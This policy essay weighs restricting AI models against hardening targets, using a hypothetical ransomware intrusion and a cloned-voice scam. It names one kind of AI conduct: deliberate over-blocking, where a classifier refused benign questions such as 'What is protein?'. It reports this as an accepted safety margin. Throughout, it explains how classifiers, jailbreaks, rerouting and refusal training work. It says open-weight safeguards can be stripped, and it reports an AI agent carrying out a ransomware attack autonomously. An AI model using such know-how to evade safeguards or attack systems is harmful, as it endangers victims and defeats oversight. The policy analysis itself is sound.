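# Hardening Targets or Restricting AI Models: Who Should Carry the Burden of Preventing AI-Enabled Cyber-Attacks and Fraud

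## The choice, and who could stop an AI-assisted attack or scam

In AI-assisted cyber-attacks and scams, the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work, such as searching software for weaknesses, running commands inside somebody else's network, or imitating a relative's voice. Most of these crimes existed before AI, but the models make some of them cheaper, faster and more numerous. Society can respond by limiting what AI companies let their models do, or by strengthening the software, organisations, payment systems and people that criminals attack. Both approaches cost money and cause inconvenience, but they affect different people, so society has to decide how to divide the burden.

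Nine parties could step in to stop an AI-assisted attack or scam. The AI provider is the company that trains a model and offers it to users or publishes it for anyone to run. The software maker wrote the program containing the weakness that an attacker exploits. The others are the organisation under attack, the online platforms and telecoms companies that carry messages and calls, the bank that sends a payment, the bank that receives it, the individual victim, and the police. Two invented cases show where each of them could step in.

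### A ransomware intrusion

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. Suppose a gang attacks a wholesaler of plumbing parts with 200 employees, some of whom connect from home through a remote-access program.

The gang first needs a flaw in that program, a mistake in the code that lets an outsider do something the maker never intended. Finding flaws has been slow and largely manual work. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet-security engineer Rescorla (2026) points out that an AI model can get through more code than a person can and never tires. The NCSC, the UK government's cyber-security agency, expects finding flaws and writing code to exploit them to be the most significant use of AI in cyber-attacks up to 2027. The AI provider could have its model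 refuse the search, or could notice the search and close the account. The software maker could run the same search first and repair what it finds. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, thinks the long-term effect could even be positive if suppliers do this, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. The wholesaler can do little about a flaw it doesn't know about.

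Next the gang writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that the newest models can reportedly cut the time for finding flaws and engineering exploits from months to hours. Speed matters even after the software maker publishes a repair, because attackers can study the announcement and customers remain vulnerable until they install the repair. The AI provider could refuse again at this step, and the software maker could release its repair sooner. The wholesaler now has to act too, by installing the repair.

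The gang gets in by running the exploit against every copy of the program it can reach over the internet, including the wholesaler's. AI lets it attack more targets. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a real operation of this kind, uncovered by the security firm SOCRadar. Affiliates of two ransomware groups broke into internet-facing systems at scale and pursued an estimated 62 organisations. AI models carried out the intrusions, while a human operator wrote an instruction for each victim and reviewed every step. A gang may also log in with a stolen password. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network-equipment company Cisco, reports that working accounts are used at nearly every stage of ransomware attacks. When a gang gets in with a stolen password, the maker of the remote-access program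 has no flaw to repair, and much depends on how the wholesaler manages its accounts.

The gang spreads from the first machine to the servers that hold the accounts and the backups. Much of this work consists of trying a command, reading the error and trying again, which suits a model well. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu, a researcher at the security firm Bitdefender, describes an intruder who broke into a group of British schools and used ordinary Windows tools to link its network to those of other schools. He inferred the use of AI from the rhythm of the retries but could not identify the model. He notes that new links of this kind are rare and easy to set an alert for. The wholesaler, or a firm it pays to watch its network, therefore has a real chance of stopping the gang at this step, and New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to have ways of detecting and containing intruders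 across the network. The AI provider also has a chance if the model runs on the provider's own servers, since all the intruder's requests to the model pass through them.

The last stage is extortion. The gang copies payroll and legal files, locks the servers and demands payment. AI can sort and summarise the stolen records and draft threats tailored to the victim, in the victim's language, according to *AI and Ransomware*, a report from Black Kite, a company that sells risk ratings. The wholesaler can restore its systems without paying if it kept clean backups out of the gang's reach, but backups don't stop the gang from using the files it copied. The police can pursue the gang, its servers and its money, but usually too late to help this victim.

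A person directs the attack in this story, as in every attack reported until recently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, recorded no fully autonomous attack in the real world. In July, the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, which *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) presents as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and executed from end to end. According to *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (The News International, 2026), the agent scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data without human direction. Removing the human lets a gang run more attacks at once, but the same parties could still intervene.

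### A cloned-voice scam

Suppose now that a scammer wants money from a retired teacher whose grandson posts videos of himself online.

To choose a victim, the scammer needs to find someone with savings, a relative she would help, and a recording of that relative. A model can sift public posts for such pairs. Cloning tools cost less than $5 a month and many need only about 30 seconds of audio, which a scammer can take from social media, a voicemail greeting or a podcast, according to the personal-finance site Money.ca. The online platform could make it harder for strangers to collect its users' posts. The AI provider, here the company that runs the cloning tool, could require proof that the speaker has agreed. Cloudwards' *Protecting Your Family from AI Voice Cloning Scams* reports that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has criticised cloning services for lacking meaningful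 safeguards.

Then the scammer makes contact. Summers (2025) describes AI-generated voicemails that seem to come from a panicked child or grandchild, and callers who make a bank's real number appear on the screen. The telecoms company is well placed to act against the false number because it can check whether a call really comes from the number displayed. Rescorla favours wider use of such checks. They do less against a caller who says he has lost his phone and is borrowing another, because the number is genuine and the story explains why it is unfamiliar. If the scammer uses a messaging app, the job falls to the online platform.

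The persuasion takes a few minutes. The teacher hears what sounds like her grandson, in tears, saying that he has caused a car accident, that he needs £6,000 for a lawyer, and that she must not tell his mother. Scammers told this story long before AI, but they had to hope that a stranger's voice would pass on a bad line. Rescorla cites a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after hearing a fake of her daughter, and a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs because of a clone of his business partner's voice. The victim has almost no help at this step. Trend Micro's *Think It's a Loved One Calling?* (2026) recommends that families agree on a code word, verify the story and distrust any pressure to keep it secret. This is sensible advice, but to follow it, a frightened person has to stop and test someone she believes is her grandson.

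She pays through her banking app. Because she sends the money herself, banks call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam, to distinguish it from theft with a stolen card or password. AI plays almost no part in the payment itself. Her own bank can see that she has never paid this account before, and could question, delay or refuse the payment. The receiving bank can see, for instance, that the account is three weeks old and that four strangers have paid into it that morning.

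To cash out, the scammer has to move the money on before anyone freezes it. AI can help a little here. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fraudsters use fake video to get through identity checks, and an account in a false name makes it easier to move the money. The receiving bank could hold the funds, and the police could trace the people behind the account, but both have little time. According to the security company Trend Micro, the chances of recovery drop significantly after the first 24 to 48 hours, and recovery is extremely difficult once the money has been converted to cryptocurrency.

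The AI provider has its best chances to intervene early in both the scam and the ransomware attack. Banks can intervene late in the scam, but they may have no role in the ransomware attack if the gang takes its ransom in cryptocurrency.

### Two kinds of measure, and a way of getting them taken

A restriction is any limit, imposed by the provider or a government, on what a model will do or who may use it. The refusal to search for flaws and the demand for proof that a speaker had agreed to have his voice cloned were both restrictions. Hardening means making a target, which may be a system, an organisation or a person, harder to attack, or quicker to detect an attack and recover from it. The installed repair, the alarm on a new network link, the bank's delay and the family code word are all examples of hardening.

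*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction. It describes a chain of events in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm, and a first harm follows, then a wider impact. "Capability-modifying" measures affect development and spread. "Adaptation" takes both as given and reduces what comes after. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company could hinder this use by making staff contact details harder to find. It could make a first harm less likely by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. It could also keep misleading documents on its servers, so that a successful theft is worth less. Adaptation in this sense is somewhat broader than hardening, because it also includes punishing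 offenders and compensating victims.

A liability shift, by contrast, moves the cost of a loss from one party to another. If the teacher's £6,000 can't be recovered, the law could leave the loss with her, make her bank refund her, split the refund between the two banks, or make the cloning company pay. Each rule gives different parties a reason to block such calls or payments, but doesn't block any itself. A bank that must refund its customers has reason to spend money on checks and delays, which is hardening, while a cloning company that must pay has reason to find out whose voice it is copying, which is restriction. A liability shift can therefore lead someone to take either kind of measure, as a direct legal order or a subsidy could. One school of thought would place the cost on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, but the two cases suggest that people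 will disagree about who that is.

### Supervision after release, and dual use

An AI provider can help stop an attack or scam only if it can see what its model is doing, which depends on how it released the model. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send their requests to machines it controls. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

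*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains how a provider loses control over a model by publishing its weights. The provider of a closed model can monitor requests, screen them with a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks or reroutes dangerous ones), ban users, improve its safeguards when somebody finds a way around them, and withdraw the model. All of these powers depend on control over access, which publication permanently ends. A user with a downloaded copy can leave out the filters. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the weights themselves, but the user can alter them again and often undo that training easily. Nor can a provider "unrelease" a model, as Rescorla puts it, so a copy that looks safe today stays in circulation while methods of stripping its safeguards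 improve. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can still monitor its own customers, but a gang with its own hardware does not need such a company. If the wholesaler's attackers work that way, the AI provider has no opportunity to stop them at any step, but everyone else involved still does.

Open weights have advantages, which AISI also lists. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights.

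Closed models raise a separate difficulty known as dual use, which means that the same capability serves good and bad purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. Suppose an engineer at the maker of the remote-access program makes this request, and the gang, which has obtained the same code, makes it too. The correct answer is the same for both, but the engineer uses it to write a repair and the gang to write an exploit. A provider that refuses both requests slows the gang down but may leave the flaw in place for someone else to find. If it answers both, the engineer has to fix the flaw before the gang exploits it. Some requests are easier to judge, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly malicious ones, such as stealing credentials. For the rest, a provider may try to decide based on who is asking,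 for instance by giving verified security teams capabilities that it withholds from the public.

These approaches can be combined. Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation as a complement to limits on models. OpenAI screens requests and has also committed $10 million in credits to defensive work. Rescorla thinks it impractical to keep AI from sophisticated attackers and would concentrate on the downstream effects, but grants that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective. The dispute is over where additional money, effort and legal duties should go, and it has become more pressing. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December 2026, warns that the progress of the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A government with another £10 million could spend it on testing AI providers' safeguards or on repairing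 widely used software that a few volunteers maintain. A parliament drafting one new duty could place it on the cloning company, the phone network or the bank.

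## The case for restricting what AI models will do

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) expect restrictions on AI models to become more necessary as the harm that models can do grows, although they usually prefer other remedies. They trace a misuse from the point where somebody obtains the means, through the harm, to the response afterwards. Where possible, they would act late in this sequence, when it is clearer what somebody is doing. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) later published the argument in *AI & Society*.

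### Three conditions for a restriction

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their own paper, Anderljung and Hazell consider restrictions most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: misuse would do especially significant harm, other measures have limited effect on their own, and a targeted restriction can stop criminals without hindering honest users much.

Nearly every restriction blocks some good uses along with the bad. The authors call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose to estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

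Value ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) ÷ (number of legitimate uses × average value)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on legitimate uses)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives 1,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one, and the malicious one does as much harm as 500 legitimate ones do good. The value ratio is 0.5, so the model is worth having even with no filter. A filter that blocks 80% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 40. The product of the two ratios is 20, so the filter prevents harm worth 20 times the value it destroys. If the filter instead blocked half the legitimate requests, and still 80% of the malicious ones, the product would fall to 0.8 and users would be better off without it. But if each malicious request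 did ten times as much harm, the product for even this filter would be 8. Severe harm can therefore justify a blunt restriction, which is why so much of the dispute is about how bad the worst attacks could be.

For cyber-attacks, the answer depends on the target. The wholesaler of plumbing parts would lose money and some weeks of work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national-security plan for advanced AI, describes a much worse attack, in which an attacker makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes and the power surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace. Other measures are also weakest for such targets. Operators of power and water systems often leave software unrepaired for years because they cannot interrupt the service, the maker has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version. The paper contrasts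 this with Google's Chrome browser, whose frequent updates make it more resilient. The first two conditions therefore hold much more clearly for a power grid than for a browser.

Some restrictions on cyber requests single out attackers better than others. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four groups. It prohibits some outright, including requests for ransomware, other malware and data theft. It treats writing exploits and testing a client's defences by breaking in as high-risk dual use, and blocks both until it has better ways to limit access to users it can trust. It considers scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other models can already find, low-risk and allows much of it. It classes repairing known flaws and analysing logs as benign. Refusing to write ransomware affects few honest users, but blocking exploits deprives professional testers of a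 tool they use in their work.

Fraud meets the conditions less well. Total losses are large, but a single scam usually harms one person or firm, and somebody can refund the money. More parties can also step in afterwards, including the phone company and the sending and receiving banks. Anderljung and Hazell examine spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message tailored to its recipient, and conclude that the most effective measures may be ones that reduce the harm, such as scanning incoming mail, which doesn't depend on knowing whether AI wrote the message.

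Restrictions are also harder to target, because a fraudulent email can look much like a marketing email, and a model that refused to write either would be less useful to everybody. Anderljung and Hazell still want providers to log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them. They also hope that hidden patterns in AI-written text will help others recognise it, although a criminal could have another model reword the message. Voice cloning is a better candidate for restriction. Proving that the speaker has agreed takes an honest customer a few minutes, and requiring that proof would stop a stranger from cloning the voice of the teacher's grandson.

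### Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists

Hendrycks, an AI-safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They borrow the idea of nonproliferation from nuclear policy, where governments try to keep uranium and weapon designs away from terrorists, and propose controls on AI at three points.

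Compute security means tracking the advanced chips that train and run large models. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, and the chips could estimate their own location from signal delays. Information security means protecting model weights from thieves and employees who might leak them. The goal is to stop well-resourced terrorists and disloyal insiders; keeping out a superpower's spies is considered implausible. AI security means safeguards on models the public can use, such as trained refusals, filters and identity checks, which government testers would try to break.

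Hendrycks and colleagues intend these controls for biological weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure by terrorists and small rogue states. They would limit the spread of a technology if it helps attackers more than defenders and the harm could grow to a catastrophe. They would let it spread widely if it favours defenders, and they call the matter debatable if it favours attackers but the harm stays local. By this test, restrictions aimed at the cloned-voice scam or the wholesaler's ransomware are debatable at best. They regard nonproliferation, even against terrorists, as a temporary measure that gives governments time to make infrastructure more resilient. Their case for restriction therefore assumes that somebody will do the hardening.

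### How the methods work

A provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding it for declining them during training. The model then has to classify a request as dangerous or safe based on the conversation. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the user supplies the conversation and can lie about the purpose. An attacker can also split one alarming request into several technical questions, each of which an honest user might ask.

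Safety classifiers, which screen requests and answers separately from the model, make mistakes too, so the provider has to decide whether it would rather block some harmless requests or let some harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifier blocks on purpose. Users sometimes find an unusual prompt, known as a jailbreak, that gets past the safeguards. If the margin is wide, a minor jailbreak unlocks only these probably harmless requests, and an attacker needs a more powerful one to reach anything dangerous.

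Rerouting blocked requests makes a wide safety margin easier for users to bear. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user receives a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so honest users still get some help, though not the best available. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, just after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, although Fable 5 soon answered it normally. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that it accepted many such errors in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic. The hypothetical clumsy filter passed Anderljung and Hazell's test for the same reason.

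Identity checks give the provider information that the request does not contain. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a published software flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses to provide a working exploit and may instead offer a program that checks for vulnerable versions of the software. A verified defender gets the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. If the defender then asks to run it against a live system, GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, sets up the attack. OpenAI monitors for misuse at these access levels and requires phishing-resistant logins, since anyone who took over a defender's account would gain the defender's privileges. It also asks applicants what defensive work they plan and does not approve them automatically. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful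 cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the policy as a shift from limiting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

Wybitul proposes making such checks systematic. A classifier would assign each answer to a risk category, and the system would release the answer only if the user had the credentials for that category. Everyday questions would need no credentials, while questions about advanced cyber-security might require confirmation from an employer or university. Wybitul concedes that this raises problems of privacy and unequal access. A volunteer who alone maintains a widely used program, for example, may have no institution to vouch for him.

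Monitoring accounts over time helps providers spot suspicious patterns. One request to explain a server error means little, but hundreds from one account about unrelated companies warrant a closer look. The provider can then limit or ban the account, and an identity check makes it harder for the same person to open another. Anderljung and Hazell advise providers to keep some details of their detection methods secret so that the methods are harder to evade.

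These methods work reliably only if the provider keeps the model's weights private. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A provider can also withhold a closed model's least restricted version from the public. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

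Governments can also impose limits. Under a licensing system, a provider needs permission before it releases or sells a model. An export control forbids supply to certain countries or people. In June 2026, the US government applied one to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government relented. Hendrycks and colleagues favour licences for chips but doubt that they suit AI models, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up with it. They suggest presuming developers partly responsible when somebody uses their systems to cause significant harm, which would let developers choose their own safeguards.

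### Why the burden might belong to providers

A restriction may work and still be a poor use of the next £10 million. Supporters of restrictions need several other premises to show that providers should carry more of the burden, and some of these are stronger than others.

Supporters of restrictions argue that a few companies offer the most capable models, while attackers can choose among millions of organisations and people. One improved classifier protects all these potential victims, even those who have never heard of it, whereas each organisation has to install its own repairs. The best objection is that attackers can get around the restrictions by using open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only months, according to the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Supporters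 can reply that restrictions needn't stop everyone. Anderljung and Hazell make this point about software that designs poisons, arguing that some people could train their own, but it is still worth reducing the number who can do harm. The reply is persuasive for unskilled attackers, and for any period that defenders use to prepare, but it does little to justify a permanent restriction that determined gangs can avoid.

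Providers also see misuse across many victims. Each organisation attacked by the ransomware affiliates whom SOCRadar uncovered could observe only its own intrusion, but a company hosting the affiliates' model could have noticed the pattern across all of them and closed the accounts. But a provider that sees a user's requests doesn't know what the user has permission to do, and a firm that tests its clients' security also works through many networks. Verifying users' identities would help with this problem. A careful gang can also divide its work among several accounts and providers, and sharing warnings between providers would help them detect this. Providers are therefore well placed to notice large campaigns on their own machines, but much less able to judge a single request.

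Many targets cannot protect themselves. A water company cannot shut off the water to update a control system, and no update will help a grandmother recognise a cloned voice. But others can often protect them. A software maker can fix a flaw for all its customers, and a bank can delay the grandmother's payment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and would spend money on defending them. Supporters of restriction can answer that such help takes years to reach old equipment, while an AI provider can change a classifier in days. This is a good reason to restrict models while defences are being improved, especially where a failure would endanger lives, but a weaker one where a bank could act right away.

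The last premise is the moral claim that those who create a risk should bear its cost. An AI provider earns money from a model that makes crime easier, and if others bear the losses, the provider has too little reason to prevent them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that nuclear plants operate under strict liability, so they pay for accidents even when they have not been careless. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the criminal does the harm, while restrictions burden companies that are not directly responsible and can cut the public off from tools that benefit it. Supporters can point out that the law already imposes duties on businesses that make a crime possible. Anderljung and Hazell cite an American law that lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. But these institutions pay because they can prevent fraud,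 even though they did not commit it, so the example supports charging AI providers only for harm that they are well placed to prevent. A voice-cloning company that never asks for consent is better placed to prevent harm than the maker of a model that helped polish a scammer's email.

### Unpredictable abilities and extraordinary powers

Another argument for restriction concerns abilities that no one has seen yet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the car. He admires their account and accepts much of it for the economy, but observes that cars, though they changed the world, did not turn themselves into fighter jets or viruses. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will soon improve itself, with each model building a better one,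 and rapidly acquire dangerous abilities.

Kapoor and Narayanan report the view that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products judged too dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same uncertainty, since developers train a model for months and then examine it to find out what it can do. If a new ability appears suddenly, millions of targets may have no time to prepare, but a government can order one company to delay a release.

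The argument is strong on timing, but defenders need less foresight than it implies. Clean backups help against ransomware whichever flaw let the gang in, and a bank's payment delay works even against a persuasive new scam story. The argument also does not settle how far the state's powers should reach. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson does not specify whether his side would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or restrict the movement of researchers. Surprise alone justifies something narrower, such as a period for officials to test a model before the public can use it. Anthropic has promised the US government early access of this kind to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security. A longer ban would need evidence from those tests that the model could do serious harm and that defenders could not prepare for it in time.

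## The case for hardening the systems and people under attack

If withholding a dangerous model gains only a few months, how people use those months matters a great deal. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest heavily in resilience, by which they mean a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that trying to keep capable models away from criminals permanently would be brittle and would require state powers that grow with every new model.

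### The chokepoint, and the powers needed to hold it

Controls on models work only until the attacker has a capable model of his own. A company may publish its model's weights, a thief may leak them, or somebody may find a cheaper way to train one. If nobody has strengthened the targets by then, the attacker will face few obstacles. Kapoor and Narayanan describe this approach as relying on "a single chokepoint" and compare it to a dam that will eventually break. "Single" is a slight exaggeration, since Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on chips, weights and public models, and one may work where another fails. But none of them stops a gang that is running a downloaded model on ordinary hardware. Clean backups and a well-divided network protect the wholesaler whichever model the gang uses, and even if it uses none.

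They begin their argument about state power with nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but it still took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known. A government determined to keep a capability from criminals would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable hosted ones, and eventually license each release. The same demands would arise with the next dual-use technology.

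Events in 2026 partly bear out Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that officials would reach quickly for strong powers. In early May, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, the US administration proposed mandatory vetting of new models, similar to drug approval, according to the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, describes the shutdown of public access that followed as an overreaction to a weakness that, according to Anthropic, many openly available models shared. But officials also retreated. The executive order of 2 June asked only for a 30-day review before release, and the government later relented on the export control that had led Anthropic to suspend its models.

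Kapoor and Narayanan do not object to every restriction. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the degree that it has three features:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that officials anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal law-making, for instance through an emergency declaration.

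The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if something less restrictive would work. The June export control comes close to having all three. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on their scale, and they think it could give defenders useful time. A filter that a provider adopts voluntarily isn't a government intervention, so the test hardly applies to it.

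The second feature would also count against making banks delay suspicious payments, since banks don't commit the fraud either. The test is a good guide to how far a government should go by decree, but it can't determine whether AI providers or banks should have a given duty.

### Fuzzers and encryption

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of malformed inputs to other software and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, but governments did not ban them. Defenders adopted them, funded much of their development and often used them more effectively than attackers did, because defenders had fuller access to the software being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites,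 and that earlier government help with security might have reduced the damage.

Fuzzers are a weaker precedent for the newest models. A crash found by a fuzzer shows an attacker that something is wrong, but a skilled person usually has to work out whether it offers a way in. Mythos does much of that work too. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and combined several flaws into single attacks. Some of the flaws it found were decades old and had survived millions of automated tests, according to ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. The experience with fuzzers is therefore a good reason to give defenders powerful tools, but it is weak evidence that society has already absorbed this change.

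Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption as their example of a restriction that failed. The US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed built-in access for itself, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these limits, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. This is a fair warning that a ban can harm defenders. But encryption mainly protects its user, and officials feared it would hide criminals, whereas a model that writes exploits can do the damage directly. Kapoor and Narayanan also give a contrasting case, in which Americans accepted a lasting growth in federal surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

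### Using the head start

Helen Toner, an AI-policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, shares much of the alarm behind *Superintelligence Strategy*. She agrees that AI could help terrorists attack critical infrastructure, that some will try, and that society is not ready. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she disputes the paper's remedy.

Toner's argument distinguishes between policies aimed at the most advanced models and policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching the few companies that can afford to build them. Monitoring every model with a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the power grid, is much harder because that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in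 computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner compares the problem to one in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Some people reply that only the gap between models matters, because defenders with the best model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this will work in some cases, but only if defenders actually use the better model. For example, a better model doesn't protect a water company's control systems if nobody has used it on them.

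She would treat the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using it to train and support infrastructure operators, build new capabilities into widely used security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

Defenders can get more time to prepare if testers detect a dangerous skill earlier or if its spread is delayed. Suppose a closed model first gains such a skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. If testers notice the skill only in May, defenders have two months to prepare. Better testing could give them the full six, and holding back the open-weight model until October would add three more. Toner supports both approaches, including limited restrictions that delay the spread of a capability. She understands Hendrycks and colleagues to want to prevent access indefinitely,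 but they too present nonproliferation as a way to gain time for strengthening infrastructure. The practical disagreement is smaller than her title suggests, and concerns how much freedom to give up and how much money to spend on the delay.

The delay is short in any case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. It also makes societal resilience a separate pillar of its research agenda for the first time. Some threats may leave no time to prepare. Toner says a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that people can also become more dangerous by combining an existing model with sensitive data. Toner does not promise that preparation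 will be enough, and she doubts that society will cope if several new threats arrive within a few years.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues offer a framework for deciding what to prepare, which divides measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. If a terrorist group used AI to attack a power grid, avoidance would make the attack harder to attempt or less attractive, for example through international agreements to prosecute the attackers and better detection of intruders in control systems. Defence would reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, with operators repairing flaws with the help of AI and warning each other about intrusions. Remedy would limit the suffering after the power fails. Hospitals would switch to backup generators, engineers would carry out a rehearsed restart, and a compensation scheme would spread the cost.

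The advantage of this scheme is that a failure at one stage leaves the others in place. For example, a hospital's generator still works even if the attackers used a method no one had foreseen. However, the scheme doesn't help with setting priorities, and it is presented without any claim about the merits of the measures it lists.

Preparation also affects which restrictions are necessary. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a model's release partly by how much harm the receiving society can absorb. Releasing the same weights might be acceptable in a country with well-defended hospitals but not in one without them. By this reasoning, people who want open-weight models to remain legal have a particular interest in hardening.

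Rescorla prefers to tackle the downstream effects of misuse because he takes a bleaker view of the technology. He argues that restrictions can at best force well-funded attackers, even those with no expertise in AI, to supply their own hardware and accept slightly worse results. He thinks the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Since nearly all software is potentially vulnerable, he would start by protecting hospitals, transport, power and water, along with widely used open-source programs that have no large company behind them.

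### How the main methods work

To find a flaw in software, a model can read the code, suggest an input that might break it and test that input. The maker then has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else and publish it, and customers have to install it. Attackers with similar tools are likely to find the same flaws, so Rescorla doubts that defenders can always finish first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos, and he warns against treating Mozilla's success as typical. One of his sources argues that a program contains a finite number of flaws and that defenders will eventually remove them. Rescorla accepts that this is possible in the long run.

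Memory-safe code removes a whole class of flaws. Programs in older languages such as C can read or write outside the memory set aside for a task. An attacker might send a 5,000-character name to a program that has reserved room for 50, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring data and changes what the program does. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by rejecting the code before it runs or stopping the program when it tries to go outside the memory it was given. Rewriting old software used to cost too much, but AI is changing that. Rescorla cites Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which its developers moved to Rust in under two weeks with Anthropic's Fable. Bun was originally written in Zig, though, and there are fewer examples of moving from C. Engineers also struggle to review so much new code, and a rewrite can introduce mistakes.

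Network separation limits what an intruder can reach. The wholesaler could put its warehouse scanners, office computers and payroll server on separate parts of the network, with a filter between them that allows only the connections each one needs. A gang that took over a warehouse scanner would then have to get past the filter to reach payroll. The drawback is upkeep, because staff keep asking for exceptions and each new connection is a possible route for an intruder.

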